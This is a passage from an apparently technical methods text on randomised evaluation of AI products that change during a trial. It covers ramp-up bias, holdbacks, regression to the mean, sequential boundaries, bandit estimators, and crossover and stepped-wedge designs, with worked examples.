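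### How a ramp-up distorts the result

Companies usually ramp up an untried version, giving it to a small share of users and raising that share in steps. They seldom give it to half their users on the first day. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes the trade-off at LinkedIn, where ramping too slowly wasted time and ramping too fast led to poor decisions.

A ramp-up can also bias the estimate. Suppose that 2,000 people each do one task in each period of the running example. The company gives the tool to 10% of them in period 1 and 50% in period 2.

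| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Both periods pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 36 errors among 200 users (18%) | 100 among 1,000 (10%) | 136 among 1,200 (11.3%) |
| Without the tool | 360 errors among 1,800 users (20%) | 160 among 1,000 (16%) | 520 among 2,800 (18.6%) |
| Errors prevented per hundred tasks | 2 | 6 | 7.2 |

The pooled figure is larger than the effect of either version because errors were rarer for everyone in period 2, and five sixths of the people with the tool come from that period, compared with just over a third of the people without it. If both groups had the same mix of periods as the people with the tool, the error rate without the tool would be 16.7% and the difference would be 5.3 points. The remaining 1.9 points of the pooled figure come from the time trend.

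A harmful tool could pass this test. If it raised the error rate by one percentage point in each period, its users would average 17.7% and everyone else 18.6%, so it would appear to help. This is Simpson's paradox again, with periods in place of clinics. Microsoft's *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* warns that a gradual ramp-up makes it easy to pick the wrong winner. The risk is greater when an algorithm sets the shares. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketing test in which an algorithm sent most of the traffic to message A after day 8, although message B had done better on most days.

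As in a platform trial, the solution is to compare users within each period of constant shares and then average the differences. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) divides a ramp-up into such periods, and Optimizely, which sells testing software, builds a similar calculation into its product. Neither method has to estimate the time trend, because the trend cancels within each period. In the example, the differences are 2 and 6. Weighting the periods equally gives 4, and weighting them by the number of tool users gives 5.3. A regression with a term for the period gives about 4.9, because it gives more weight to the period with the more even split. Any such average lies between 2 and 6.

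A team can also prevent the problem by enlarging both groups together. Zhang and colleagues assigned 1% of users to each group for four days, then 10%. In the running example, if each group has 200 people in period 1 and 1,000 in period 2, simple pooling gives 5.3, which is the correct mixed-version effect for those participants. People outside the two groups keep the old arrangement and stay out of the comparison.

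### Two kinds of holdback

When a test ends well, the company often releases the new version to everyone, which leaves no control group. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test of an AI assistant among 5,940 of Alibaba's customer service agents in early 2024. Alibaba gave the assistant to all agents the day after the test ended, so the experiment could not show whether the effect lasted.

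A holdback withholds either the latest update or the whole AI system from a randomly chosen group. If the group stays on the previous version, comparing it with everyone else measures the effect of one update, which is 4 points in the running example. If the group has no AI at all, the comparison measures the total effect the product has accumulated since launch, which is 6 points.

Companies often hold back only a small share of users because they expect the new version to be better, but a small holdback makes the estimate of the update's effect imprecise. Holding back 5% of 2,000 users leaves 100 people on version A, and the 95% interval for the effect would extend about 7 points either way. Having an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point effect requires holding back roughly 600 users, even if the group on version B is very large.

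While a holdback group goes without AI for a long period, everyone else receives one version after another, as in the trial arm that takes every update. Sigerson and colleagues call this an evolving treatment and write a user's outcome at time t as Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ), where each Z is the treatment at one date. Isolating the effect of one refinement within that sequence, or predicting the long-term effect of the final version, remains an open problem. A company that wants both answers can keep a small group without AI for years and, after each release, briefly keep a separate group on the old version.

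Adding up the results of successive A/B tests is a poor substitute for a comparison with the group without AI. When Microsoft replaced three Copilot models with a single model in two phases, it chose not to multiply the two results into a total because the phases had different controls, dates and users. The sum of the estimated effects of released updates also tends to be too high, because companies release the updates that tested well, and some of those tested well by luck.

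Udeshi and colleagues ran over 40 experiments on Khanmigo in five months and report a cumulative gain of 10% in how often students got the next question right. They don't mention using a holdback to measure that total. They also saw their main measures improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because the students who used the platform then were more motivated. A simple comparison of the start and end of the five months could include such changes.

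Long holdbacks cost money and reduce users' goodwill. Engineers have to maintain the old version, its users miss improvements, and an outside provider may retire the underlying model. Platforms therefore tend to reserve long holdbacks for their most important changes.

### Features that change together

A release often contains several changes. A factorial design randomises each one separately, so every combination occurs. Suppose version B has a new model and a new warning box, and 500 people use each combination.

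| Error rate | Old warning box | New warning box |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 14% (version A) | 13% |
| New model | 12% | 10% (version B) |

The new model prevents 2 errors per hundred tasks with the old box and 3 with the new one, an average of 2.5. The new box prevents 1 error per hundred tasks with the old model and 2 with the new one, an average of 1.5. The two averages add up to the full update's effect of 4 errors prevented per hundred tasks, and each is estimated from all 2,000 people. The interaction is the 1 additional error per hundred tasks that the new model prevents when paired with the new box instead of the old one. Its standard error is twice that of either average, so measuring it as precisely would take four times as many people.

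When an experiment tests several changes together, researchers can't separate their effects. In one Copilot experiment, Microsoft kept the model fixed and stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, and users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. Another experiment changed the model and the display settings together and found a 10.1% reduction. Since settings alone can have a larger effect than that, we can learn little about the model from the second result.

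Zhang and colleagues had a chance to run a factorial test when Google replaced the model behind its design tool midway through their 54-day study. They were testing an extra planning step, and the upgrade reached both groups. Server errors in the control group fell from 1.30% of tasks to 0.33%, but no users stayed on the old model, so the drop could have had another cause. They could still measure the planning step's effect because each period had its own controls. In relative terms, the step raised server errors by 4% before the upgrade and 16% afterwards. Both increases are about 0.05 percentage points, so the upgrade probably did not worsen the step's effect on errors.

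Some features exist only when another is present. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) randomly assigned one of three models to each of the 156 participants who searched for live events by chat, since the model could not vary for people without chat. The differences between models were not significant, but with about 52 people per model, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation.

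A company can get much of the benefit of a factorial design by running many tests at once and randomising each one independently. Khan Academy does this, but runs two tests on separate conversations if their changes would conflict.

### Users who influence one another

Colleagues share tips, so people on version B might teach a useful habit to people on version A. If that lowered A's error rate from 14% to 13%, the measured effect of the update would shrink from 4 points to 3. Some features also involve two people at once, such as an AI summary that both sides of a call can see.

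Randomising whole teams or sites keeps most of this contact inside one group. It costs precision, because people in the same team tend to have similar outcomes. The effective number of participants is roughly

number of people / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the team size and r is the correlation between teammates' outcomes. With 2,000 people in teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the trial is only as precise as one that randomised 1,026 unconnected people. The number of teams matters too, since a lottery among six sites can easily put the three best in one group. If whole teams are impractical, researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest recruiting people who are unlikely to meet, or scheduling the groups at different times. Different times would bring back the time trend, however, so the schedule should alternate.

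A permanent holdback can shrink the effects measured in other experiments on connected users. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work only if neither person in a pair is in the holdback. With a 20% holdback, someone in a small experiment could use the new feature with only about 80% of their contacts, so the measured effect would be about a fifth too small. The paper corrects for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in actual exposure.

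### Novelty and carry-over

People may use a feature more in its first week because it is new, or do worse with it because they are still learning. Specialists at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that such effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data. A Pinterest feature increased the number of daily users by 7% soon after its release, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. At Netflix, however, deciding after two weeks would have led to the same decision as waiting two months in 95% of 200 tests.

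To look for a novelty effect, an analyst can plot the update's effect by days since each user's first exposure. An effect can also shrink for reasons other than novelty. Khan Academy found that students who wanted answers learned new ways to get them from each improved version of the tutor, which undid some of the gain.

Carry-over occurs when the old version still affects people who now have the new one, or the reverse. Assigning versions by conversation makes this more likely, because a student who learns to show their working with one version may also do so with the other. The two versions will then look more alike than they are.

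Carry-over can also exaggerate a difference. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's standard Gemini model with one trained further on the company's own code. Developers did not know which model they had, but some in the control group, who had evidently used the specialised model before, complained that quality had dropped and looked for ways to get it back. For them, the experiment measured the effect over seven working days of losing the better model, which may differ from the effect of gaining it. Analysing newcomers to the specialised model separately would help to distinguish the two effects.

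### Recent experiments on live AI products

Companies have published several experiments that randomised models or AI features among real users. Besides those described above, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared models in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) tested a language model that reorders property recommendations.

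| Experiment | What was randomised | Size | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 4 Sonnet; later, Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-5 | 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, including tests of other features | Ratings 5.9% higher with Claude 4 than with 3.7, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude 4 |
| Kini and colleagues | Standard or specialised Gemini | 29,000 developers, seven working days | 23% fewer rounds of conversation; accepted code 17% more likely to survive |
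| Udeshi and colleagues | GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 as the tutor | Tests usually last one to two weeks | Tutor gave away answers 97% less often; conversations 10% longer |
| *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* | Three separate models, or a new model replacing two of them | A small share of users; most tests last at least a week | Suggestions appeared 6.8% sooner |
| Zhang and colleagues | Planning step or none | 3.39 million tasks, 54 days | No clear change in corrections; slightly slower |
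| Tannenbaum | No chatbot, Javo or GPT-5.2 | 14.8 million visitors, five months | Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% over no chatbot, and purchases and other conversions among chat users by 22% over GPT-5.2 |
| *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* | Reordered or original recommendations | Over 200,000 recommendation records, one month | Clicks up 5.3% |

The same update can have different effects in different parts of a product. When Khan Academy moved the component that checks Khanmigo's mathematics from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, students got the next question right 3.4% more often, although the margin of error was also 3.4%. The same change to the main tutor produced no significant difference on that measure. Testing many updates on several measures will also produce some significant results by chance. Forty updates with no effect, each judged on eight measures, would produce about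 16 at the usual 5% threshold.

The OpenHands results depend on user ratings, but users rated only about 5% of sessions, so Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings. The interval for Claude 4 compared with Claude 3.7 was −4.0% to 11.8% with human ratings alone and 2.0% to 8.1% with the predictions added. The published interval is probably too narrow, because the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings. That should narrow an interval by about 4%, but the paper reports an average narrowing of 40%. The comparison with GPT-5 is still instructive because GPT-5 beat Claude 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks.

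Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The design is still worth copying. Javo was frozen a week before the trial, both chatbots had the same prompts and tools, and a group without a chatbot showed whether either was better than none.

### When a holdback is unacceptable

Withholding an update is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps. But when an update stops a medical tool from recommending dangerous doses, the company already knows that the old version can hurt people, and measuring that harm more precisely is rarely worth the injuries.

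Facebook once left a random group of users with fewer of the rules that demote clickbait and similar posts. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users were more active than others after one month but less active after two years, so a short test would have been misleading. To learn this, Facebook gave some people a worse service for two years, which may be tolerable for clickbait but would not be for a chatbot's replies to suicidal users.

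A short random delay is often a reasonable compromise. Many companies already release updates in stages because their servers or support staff can't handle everyone at once. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considers these staged releases an inexpensive and neglected source of evidence. If the company randomly chooses who gets the update first, comparing those users with the ones still waiting is a true experiment. If it instead starts with one region or with its paying customers, an analyst has to assume that those users would have fared like the rest without the update.

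The length of delay needed to detect an effect depends on how many people use the service. An 80% chance of detecting the fall from 14% to 10% in the running example requires about 1,030 people in each group. A service with 2,000 different users a day could reach that number with a delay of about one day. A clinic that sees 2,000 patients a year would need to withhold the update for about a year.

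The delay before the second group gets the update also has to be long enough for the outcome to appear. Two days is long enough to measure crashes, refusals and immediate mistakes, but too short for exam marks or treatment failure within 14 days. Once both groups have the update, any later comparison is between people who have had it for, say, 30 days and people who have had it for 28. With a short delay, the data also come mainly from frequent users, who may respond differently from people who log in once a month.

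If even a day's delay is too dangerous, the company should update everyone at once. It can still run the old version on a sample of new requests without showing users the results, as Penda did with AI Consult, and count how often the fix changes the output. That count doesn't measure how many people would have acted on the old advice.

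## Updates made in response to the trial's own results

A random delay works when an update is ready and the team only has to decide who gets it first. But often the trial's own results prompt the update. An engineer sets out to fix the tool because errors rise at one site, or because it seems to do worse than the controls.

When bad results prompt an update, later results would tend to improve whatever the engineer changed, because part of any bad week is usually chance. Scheduled updates avoid this bias because they are as likely to follow a lucky week as an unlucky one. Updating in response to results also makes the mixed-version effect depend partly on chance, since a bad run early in the trial brings version B in sooner and gives it more weight.

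### A useless patch that seems to work

Suppose 20 sites use the same tool, each has handled 200 cases, and the true error rate is 10% at every site. By chance alone, the observed rates will vary around 10% with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 such rates is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the site with the most errors should show a rate of about 14%, or 28 errors instead of 20.

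The team sends that site a patch that does nothing. Because of regression to the mean, the site will tend to make about 20 errors over the next 200 cases, like the other sites, and the patch will seem to have cut its errors by more than a quarter.

A significance test on the worst site does little to prevent mistaking chance for a local problem. If every site has a true error rate of 10%, any given site has only about a 4% chance of making 28 or more errors, so that many errors looks like good evidence of a problem there. But the chance that at least one of 20 sites makes that many is well over half.

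This can happen even when the sites differ. If their true rates varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the partial pooling formula would give an estimated true rate of about 11.9% for a site observed at 14%. Just over half of the site's excess over the average would disappear without a patch.

The team therefore can't use the cases that led it to pick a site as the baseline for measuring the patch's effect. It could record a new batch of cases at the site before patching. Better, it could take the ten worst sites and patch five at random. Both groups will drift back towards the average by the same expected amount, so the difference between them estimates the patch's effect. If each site randomises its own participants, comparing the patched tool with concurrent controls also gives a fair estimate of the patched version's effect, but not of its improvement over the old version.

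### Testing the same trial repeatedly

A team that updates a tool in response to trial results has to keep looking at them. If the tool has no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the team tests at equal intervals as the data build up, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14% with five tests and about 19% with ten. Five tests on separate data would give a higher chance, 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), because they wouldn't reuse earlier data. A team that never stopped testing would eventually get a false positive.

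Clinical trials usually deal with this through group-sequential boundaries, which set a stricter threshold for each planned look. At look k the analyst computes

Zₖ = estimated effect / standard error

and stops if Zₖ, ignoring its sign, passes the boundary. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, Pocock's boundary is 2.41 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is 2.04 × √(5/k), which is very demanding early on and almost normal at the end. The last row of the table applies them to the earlier example, in which a trial needs 490 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 16% to 10%.

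| Look | One test at the end | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | – | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | – | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | – | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Most people needed per group | 490 | 602 | 504 |

Pocock's boundary adds 23% to the maximum size of the trial, and O'Brien–Fleming's adds 3%. If the effect is as large as planned, both let the trial stop early often enough to reduce the average size to about 400 per group. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary is poor at catching serious harm early, so trials often set a separate, looser boundary for harm.

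These boundaries suit a trial with a timetable. Software teams tend to watch a dashboard and stop when they feel they have seen enough. A confidence sequence allows for that. *Design-Based Inference for Multi-arm Bandits* defines it as a series of intervals V₁, V₂, … that satisfies

Pr(μₜ lies in Vₜ at every time t) ≥ 1 − α

where μₜ is the true value at time t and α is the permitted error rate, such as 5%. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of being right at one time fixed in advance, whereas here the whole series has a 95% chance of never being wrong. The team can therefore stop at any moment, for any reason. A common large-sample version is

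estimate ± s × √[(1 + m/n) × (ln(1 + n/m) + 2 ln(1/α))]

where n is the number of participants so far, s is the ordinary standard error and m is a number the team fixes beforehand. The usual 95% interval multiplies s by 1.96. This one multiplies it by 3.04 at best, when n is about eight times m, by 3.8 when the trial is a tenth of that size and by 3.2 when it is ten times as large. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) makes the same point about its own sequences, which a team can tune for a planned sample size and still extend beyond it.

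With this flexibility, a trial needs about 2.4 times as many participants to get an interval as narrow as the ordinary one. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 16% to 10% takes up to roughly 800 people per group instead of 490, although a larger effect would end the trial much sooner. The extra participants hardly matter for a service with thousands of users a day, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes how Adobe built the method into its testing product. A clinic would usually do better with five planned looks at the data.

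Confidence sequences have another advantage when the system changes, because those in *Design-Based Inference for Multi-arm Bandits* (2023) allow the true value to vary over time. If people are still randomly assigned to the tool or to no tool, a suitable sequence can keep covering the tool's average effect to date, which is the mixed-version effect, even when the team has changed the version because of earlier results. Neither method fixes the before-and-after comparison at the worst site, because both control the errors that come from checking results repeatedly but not those that come from choosing which site to check.

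### Randomising the same person many times

Some systems update themselves using participants' results. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that try an action, observe the response and adjust what they do next. Under a strict definition, every adjustment makes a new version of the system. A trial can still have a well-defined treatment if the team fixes the learning rule in advance and tests the rule itself. The result is then a policy effect, which is the effect of whatever the rule produces.

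Such trials often build on the micro-randomised trial, which randomises each person again every time the system could act. Hrynyschyn, Prediger and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions*, describe its use for HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. The app could act five times a day for 42 days, so it could randomise each person up to 210 times. The analysis compares moments when a person received a suggestion with those when they did not, so it needs no separate control group. It estimates the short-term effect of one suggestion, which may differ from the effect of having the app for a year.

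The same design can test parts of an AI product. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) reports a five-week trial in which students practised therapy skills with a simulated client. After each practice, the software randomly selected whether students got AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said. Students rated how much they learned on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged 4.61 when students reflected on the whole session without feedback. Adding AI feedback to this kind of reflection raised the rating by only 0.05, but feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks raised it by 1.29 (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29). Students rated only 91 of the 171 practices, so the result could partly depend on which ones they chose to rate.

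### Bandit algorithms and the bias they create

A micro-randomised trial can keep its assignment probabilities fixed, whereas a bandit algorithm shifts them towards whichever version has worked best so far. Under Thompson sampling, one such algorithm, if version B has an 80% chance of being better than A based on the data so far, the next person has an 80% chance of getting B. Fewer participants then receive the worse version, which is the main ethical argument for using a bandit.

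The drawback is that simple averages become biased. Suppose a version works half the time, and an algorithm tries it on one person, then on a second only if it worked for the first. The recorded success rate will be 0% in half of such trials, 50% in a quarter, and 100% in a quarter. The average is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%, because the algorithm drops a version that fails at first, before later successes could raise its recorded rate.

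The usual correction weights each outcome by the inverse of its probability of being seen:

estimated average under B = (1/n) × Σ (outcome / p), summed over the people who got B

Here n is the total number of people, and p is the probability with which the algorithm assigned B to that person. Someone who got B with a 10% chance counts ten times, to represent themselves and the nine similar people who probably got something else. The estimate is unbiased even though p depends on earlier results, but it becomes erratic when p is tiny and impossible when p is zero, as it was after a failure in the example. The protocol should therefore set a minimum for every probability, and the log has to store p for every decision. Gazi and colleagues also describe doubly robust estimators, which combine these weights with a model of the outcomes and remain consistent if either the weights or the model is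 right.

### Why pooled learning links participants

One person rarely supplies enough data for an algorithm to learn from, so many systems pool data from all participants. If one participant ignores all her prompts this week, the algorithm may send fewer to everyone next week. Each person's record then depends partly on other people's, even if they never meet.

Ordinary standard errors assume independent records. When records are dependent, chance variation can affect the whole group instead of averaging out. If the outcomes of any two people among 72 had a correlation of just 0.02, their average would be about as precise as one from 30 independent people. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2022) shows that standard methods can underestimate the variance in such trials and offers a corrected formula, the adaptive sandwich variance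 estimator. It treats the algorithm's learned settings as quantities estimated from the same participants, so the final interval accounts for uncertainty about those settings.

The correction requires that a small change in the data produce only a small change in the algorithm's probabilities. Gazi and colleagues explain that standard Thompson sampling can break this condition when its model of people's responses is wrong, as it usually is. The probabilities may then never settle, however many people take part, and two runs of the same trial could reach different conclusions. Valid methods do not yet exist for many other pooling algorithms.

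### Oralytics, a trial of a system that kept learning

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth properly. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and gave electric toothbrushes with sensors to 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm randomly decided whether to send each person a prompt, with a probability that depended on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app. Every Sunday it updated those probabilities using data from all participants. The team replaced the abrupt rule in standard Thompson sampling with a smooth one, partly to make the results replicable.

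The trial's funding rules required the team to register the algorithm in advance, so the team also planned for breakdowns. If the service failed, each phone would use the last schedule of prompts it had received. If the system could not build a schedule, it would send prompts with 50% probability. If data arrived damaged, the algorithm would store them but not learn from them. The team needed all three measures. The service was down on four days, affecting 23 or 24 people each time. The team did not have to improvise a change to the algorithm, but a separate fault ruined the data of seven participants, leaving 72 for analysis.

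Trella and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had really learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation. In the evening, for people who had brushed badly, received few prompts and not opened the app, the algorithm in the real trial had found stronger evidence that prompts help than the simulations could explain. In the morning, for people who had brushed well and used the app, it had learned that prompts do not help. A third pattern looked just as promising on a graph, but it often appeared by chance in the simulations.

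In another simulation, pooling gave an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 when the algorithm learned about each person separately. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but a gain of 0.3 seconds is small given the statistical problems pooling causes. The simulations also rest on models fitted to the same 72 people. The paper leaves the planned analysis of health outcomes for later, so it shows that a learning system can complete a registered trial intact, but not that Oralytics improves brushing.

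To find out whether the learning helps, a trial needs a group whose system does not learn. The DIAMANTE trial, described in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, had three groups of people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The first got daily texts chosen by a learning algorithm, the second got daily texts chosen at random, and the third got only a weekly message about mood. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the learning.

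A system that predicts risk can also become less accurate when it is retrained on outcomes that its own predictions helped improve. Fosset and colleagues give the example of a sepsis alert that leads doctors to treat high-risk patients sooner. More of them survive, and a model retrained on those records may underestimate the risk to similar patients. A trial's control group is a partial safeguard because it still shows what happens without the alert.

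### What became of continuous evaluation

Health researchers proposed building updates into evaluation well before the current generation of AI. *Continuous evaluation of evolving behavioral intervention technologies* (2013), by David Mohr's group in Chicago, described a system for evaluating apps and websites that help people change their behaviour. The system would resemble a platform trial with no end date. It would assign users among several apps, or several versions of one app, collect outcomes continuously, drop versions that did worse and admit new ones at any point.

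Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015), in *Trials of Intervention Principles*, argued that a trial should test the principle behind an app, such as setting goals and monitoring progress, while the team keeps improving the software. The team writes down the principle beforehand and may then change anything that doesn't alter it. In a trial of self-monitoring, the team could let people scan a barcode instead of typing in their lunch, but it couldn't add a social network, because encouragement from friends could explain a good result.

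Mohr and colleagues also suggest small randomised tests inside the treatment group when developers can't choose between two fixes. They would accept a 50% false-positive rate for these tests because, if neither fix is the safer default, choosing either of two equally good fixes does no harm. Accepting this rate reduces the number of people needed per group in the running example from 490 to about 145. Mohr and colleagues warn that the result can guide only the choice within the trial.

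The proposal's weakness is that the trial judges a principle, but people can only install a particular version. If the first version did harm and the final one works, a verdict on "goal setting by phone" averages their effects. The verdict also depends on the investigators' judgement that no change altered the principle, and the investigators want the trial to succeed.

Few researchers seem to have taken up continuous evaluation under that name. Pham, Wiljer and Cafazzo (2016), in *Beyond the Randomized Controlled Trial*, examined 71 trials of health apps registered in the year to November 2015, found that 57 were conventional randomised trials, and concluded that methods had "not deviated" from the common ones. Hrynyschyn and colleagues searched for alternatives in 2021 and found eight studies, none of which used continuous evaluation. Anis, Benzies and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison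 of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions*, still describe it as a proposal by Mohr's group and consider it of limited use for interventions that are not digital. Their review left out reports of individual trials, so it may have missed some that used the method. Software companies do much of what the 2013 paper described, but they usually measure clicks and retention instead of health.

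Ethics committees may be one obstacle. *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science* asks them not to insist that researchers "lock down" an intervention when participants give consent. Participants could instead consent to a stated process for making changes.

### Fixed rules and urgent repairs

Fixing the update rules in advance stops a team from changing the system whenever results disappoint and then counting the rebound as progress. It also lets other researchers repeat the trial. Gazi and colleagues note that changing a learning algorithm partway through a clinical trial can invalidate the results. But nobody can foresee every fault, and participants did not agree to keep being harmed for the sake of a clean comparison.

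The conflict arises only for some faults, depending on how the team learned of them. If a tool prints a dose with the decimal point in the wrong place, anyone can see the error in the output, and the team should fix it for everyone that day, regardless of any statistical boundary. If the only evidence is that one site had poor results for a fortnight, the fault may not exist. The team can look for a cause and, if the possible harm is serious, pause the tool at that site, but it should run a randomised test of any patch based on those results alone.

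A protocol can let the team fix demonstrable faults immediately and hold improvements for scheduled releases. Mohr and colleagues treat bug fixes as the least controversial changes and suggest that people outside the core team, possibly the trial's safety board, help judge the others. They also suggest hiding the control group's results from the developers, who could then see how people use the tool without knowing whether the trial is succeeding. This removes the temptation to change the tool because the trial is going badly, but developers may still patch it after a bad week in the treatment group, when results would probably have improved anyway through regression to the mean.

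An urgent repair leaves no one on the faulty version, so the trial can't measure the update effect directly. The team may also be tempted to discard the data from before the repair. Suppose a fault causes 3 extra errors per hundred tasks for the first 20% of participants, and the repaired tool prevents 4 per hundred for the rest. The mixed-version effect is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 4, or 2.6 errors prevented per hundred tasks. Reporting only the 4 would describe the repaired version correctly but omit the harm to a fifth of the participants.

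## Separating version effects from site differences

An urgent repair usually reaches every site on the same day, but other changes often spread unevenly. One hospital installs version B in March while another waits until it has trained its staff. A third raises its alert threshold because it has few nurses, and a fourth adds its own instructions to the prompt. Each choice depends on the site, so comparing version A with version B also means comparing hospitals with different patients, staff and adoption dates.

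The same problem can arise within one company. According to *Generative AI in Action*, the software that assigns chats to Alibaba's customer service agents uses their past performance, so strong and weak agents may handle different problems. If Alibaba gave a new version to its best agents first, their results would partly reflect the customers they were sent.

### One version per site

Suppose site 1 runs version A and makes errors in 14% of tasks, while site 2 runs version B and makes errors in 10%. The table lists three possible explanations for the difference.

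| Explanation | Site 1 with A (observed) | Site 1 with B | Site 2 with A | Site 2 with B (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better, and the sites are alike | 14% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| The versions are equally good, and site 2 has easier cases | 14% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| B is worse, and site 2 has much easier cases | 14% | 16% | 8% | 10% |

All three fit the data exactly. Recruiting more people would make the observed rates more precise but would not fill in the two middle columns. A more elaborate statistical model can't fill them in either, because "uses version B" and "belongs to site 2" describe the same people. A regression that includes both variables has no unique solution, and most software drops one of them.

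A control group at each site solves part of the problem, because the team can then estimate the effect of version A at site 1 and of version B at site 2. But a difference between those two effects could still come from the sites, since the staff at site 2 might get more out of any version.

Adding sites does little to separate version effects from site differences if the sites chose their own versions. A model can treat the differences between sites as random variation, as in a meta-regression, but if the better-funded sites chose version B, its estimate of B's effect will include the effect of their funding. The team can adjust for this only if it has measured funding. To avoid relying on such adjustments, the team needs sites that run more than one version, either at the same time or one after another.

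### Both versions at every site

The most direct design randomises people to versions within each site. The team subtracts one version's error rate from the other's at each site and averages the differences. Harder cases or less experienced staff at one site affect both versions there, so their effects largely cancel.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial that used this approach to compare two products in one health system. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. From November 2024 to early January 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or keep working as usual. Compared with the control group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could easily be due to chance.

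Each of those figures compares one product with the controls, so neither directly shows whether Nabla works better than the other product. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between the products at 7.8 percentage points, with an interval from about 0 to 15.5, which is borderline evidence that Nabla works better. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the trial measured the effect of having access to each product.

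### Crossover trials

Some sites can run only one version at a time. In a crossover trial, half of these sites use version A and then version B, and the rest use B and then A. In the example below, site 2 has harder cases, errors fall by 2 per hundred tasks between the periods for reasons unrelated to the version, and B makes 4 fewer errors per hundred tasks than A.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Change |
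|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 14% (A) | 8% (B) | −6 points |
| Site 2 | 16% (B) | 18% (A) | +2 points |

The change at site 1 is the update effect plus the time trend, −4 − 2 = −6. Site 2 goes back to the older version, so its change is +4 − 2 = +2. The update effect is half the difference between the two changes, (−6 − 2)/2 = −4. A real trial needs many more than two sites, because any two may have different trends.

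This design works only if version A is still available in period 2. It is also prone to carry-over, because staff keep habits they learned from the first version. Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can wear off, but a skill may last much longer. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* lists a 2026 crossover trial of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot and Abridge, in one emergency department. The trial enrolled only 20 people, 18 of whom completed both phases. Such small trials are feasible because each person provides their own comparison.

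### Stepped-wedge trials

Staff may resist giving up a tool once they have it. In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start without the tool, adopt it in a random order, and keep it. Fosset and colleagues point out that this lets researchers compare each site with its own past and with the sites still waiting. Here is a possible schedule if the provider replaces A with B at the start of period 3.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
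|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | No tool | A | B | B |
| Wave 2 | No tool | No tool | B | B |
| Wave 3 | No tool | No tool | No tool | B |

Waves 2 and 3 provide concurrent controls for A in period 2, and wave 3 provides them for B in period 3. Period 4 has no controls, so an update released then would be very hard to evaluate. Keeping one wave without the system until the end of the study would fix this.

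The usual analysis is a mixed model:

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + sᵢ + pⱼ + θ_A Aᵢⱼ + θ_B Bᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Y is the outcome for person k at site i in period j, and μ is the baseline. The site term s is site i's difference from the average site, and the period term p is the time trend that all sites share. A is 1 when the site is running version A and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for version B. The version effects are θ_A and θ_B, and e is the remaining variation, such as chance differences between people. The model is called "mixed" because it treats the sites as random draws from a wider population but the periods and versions as fixed quantities.

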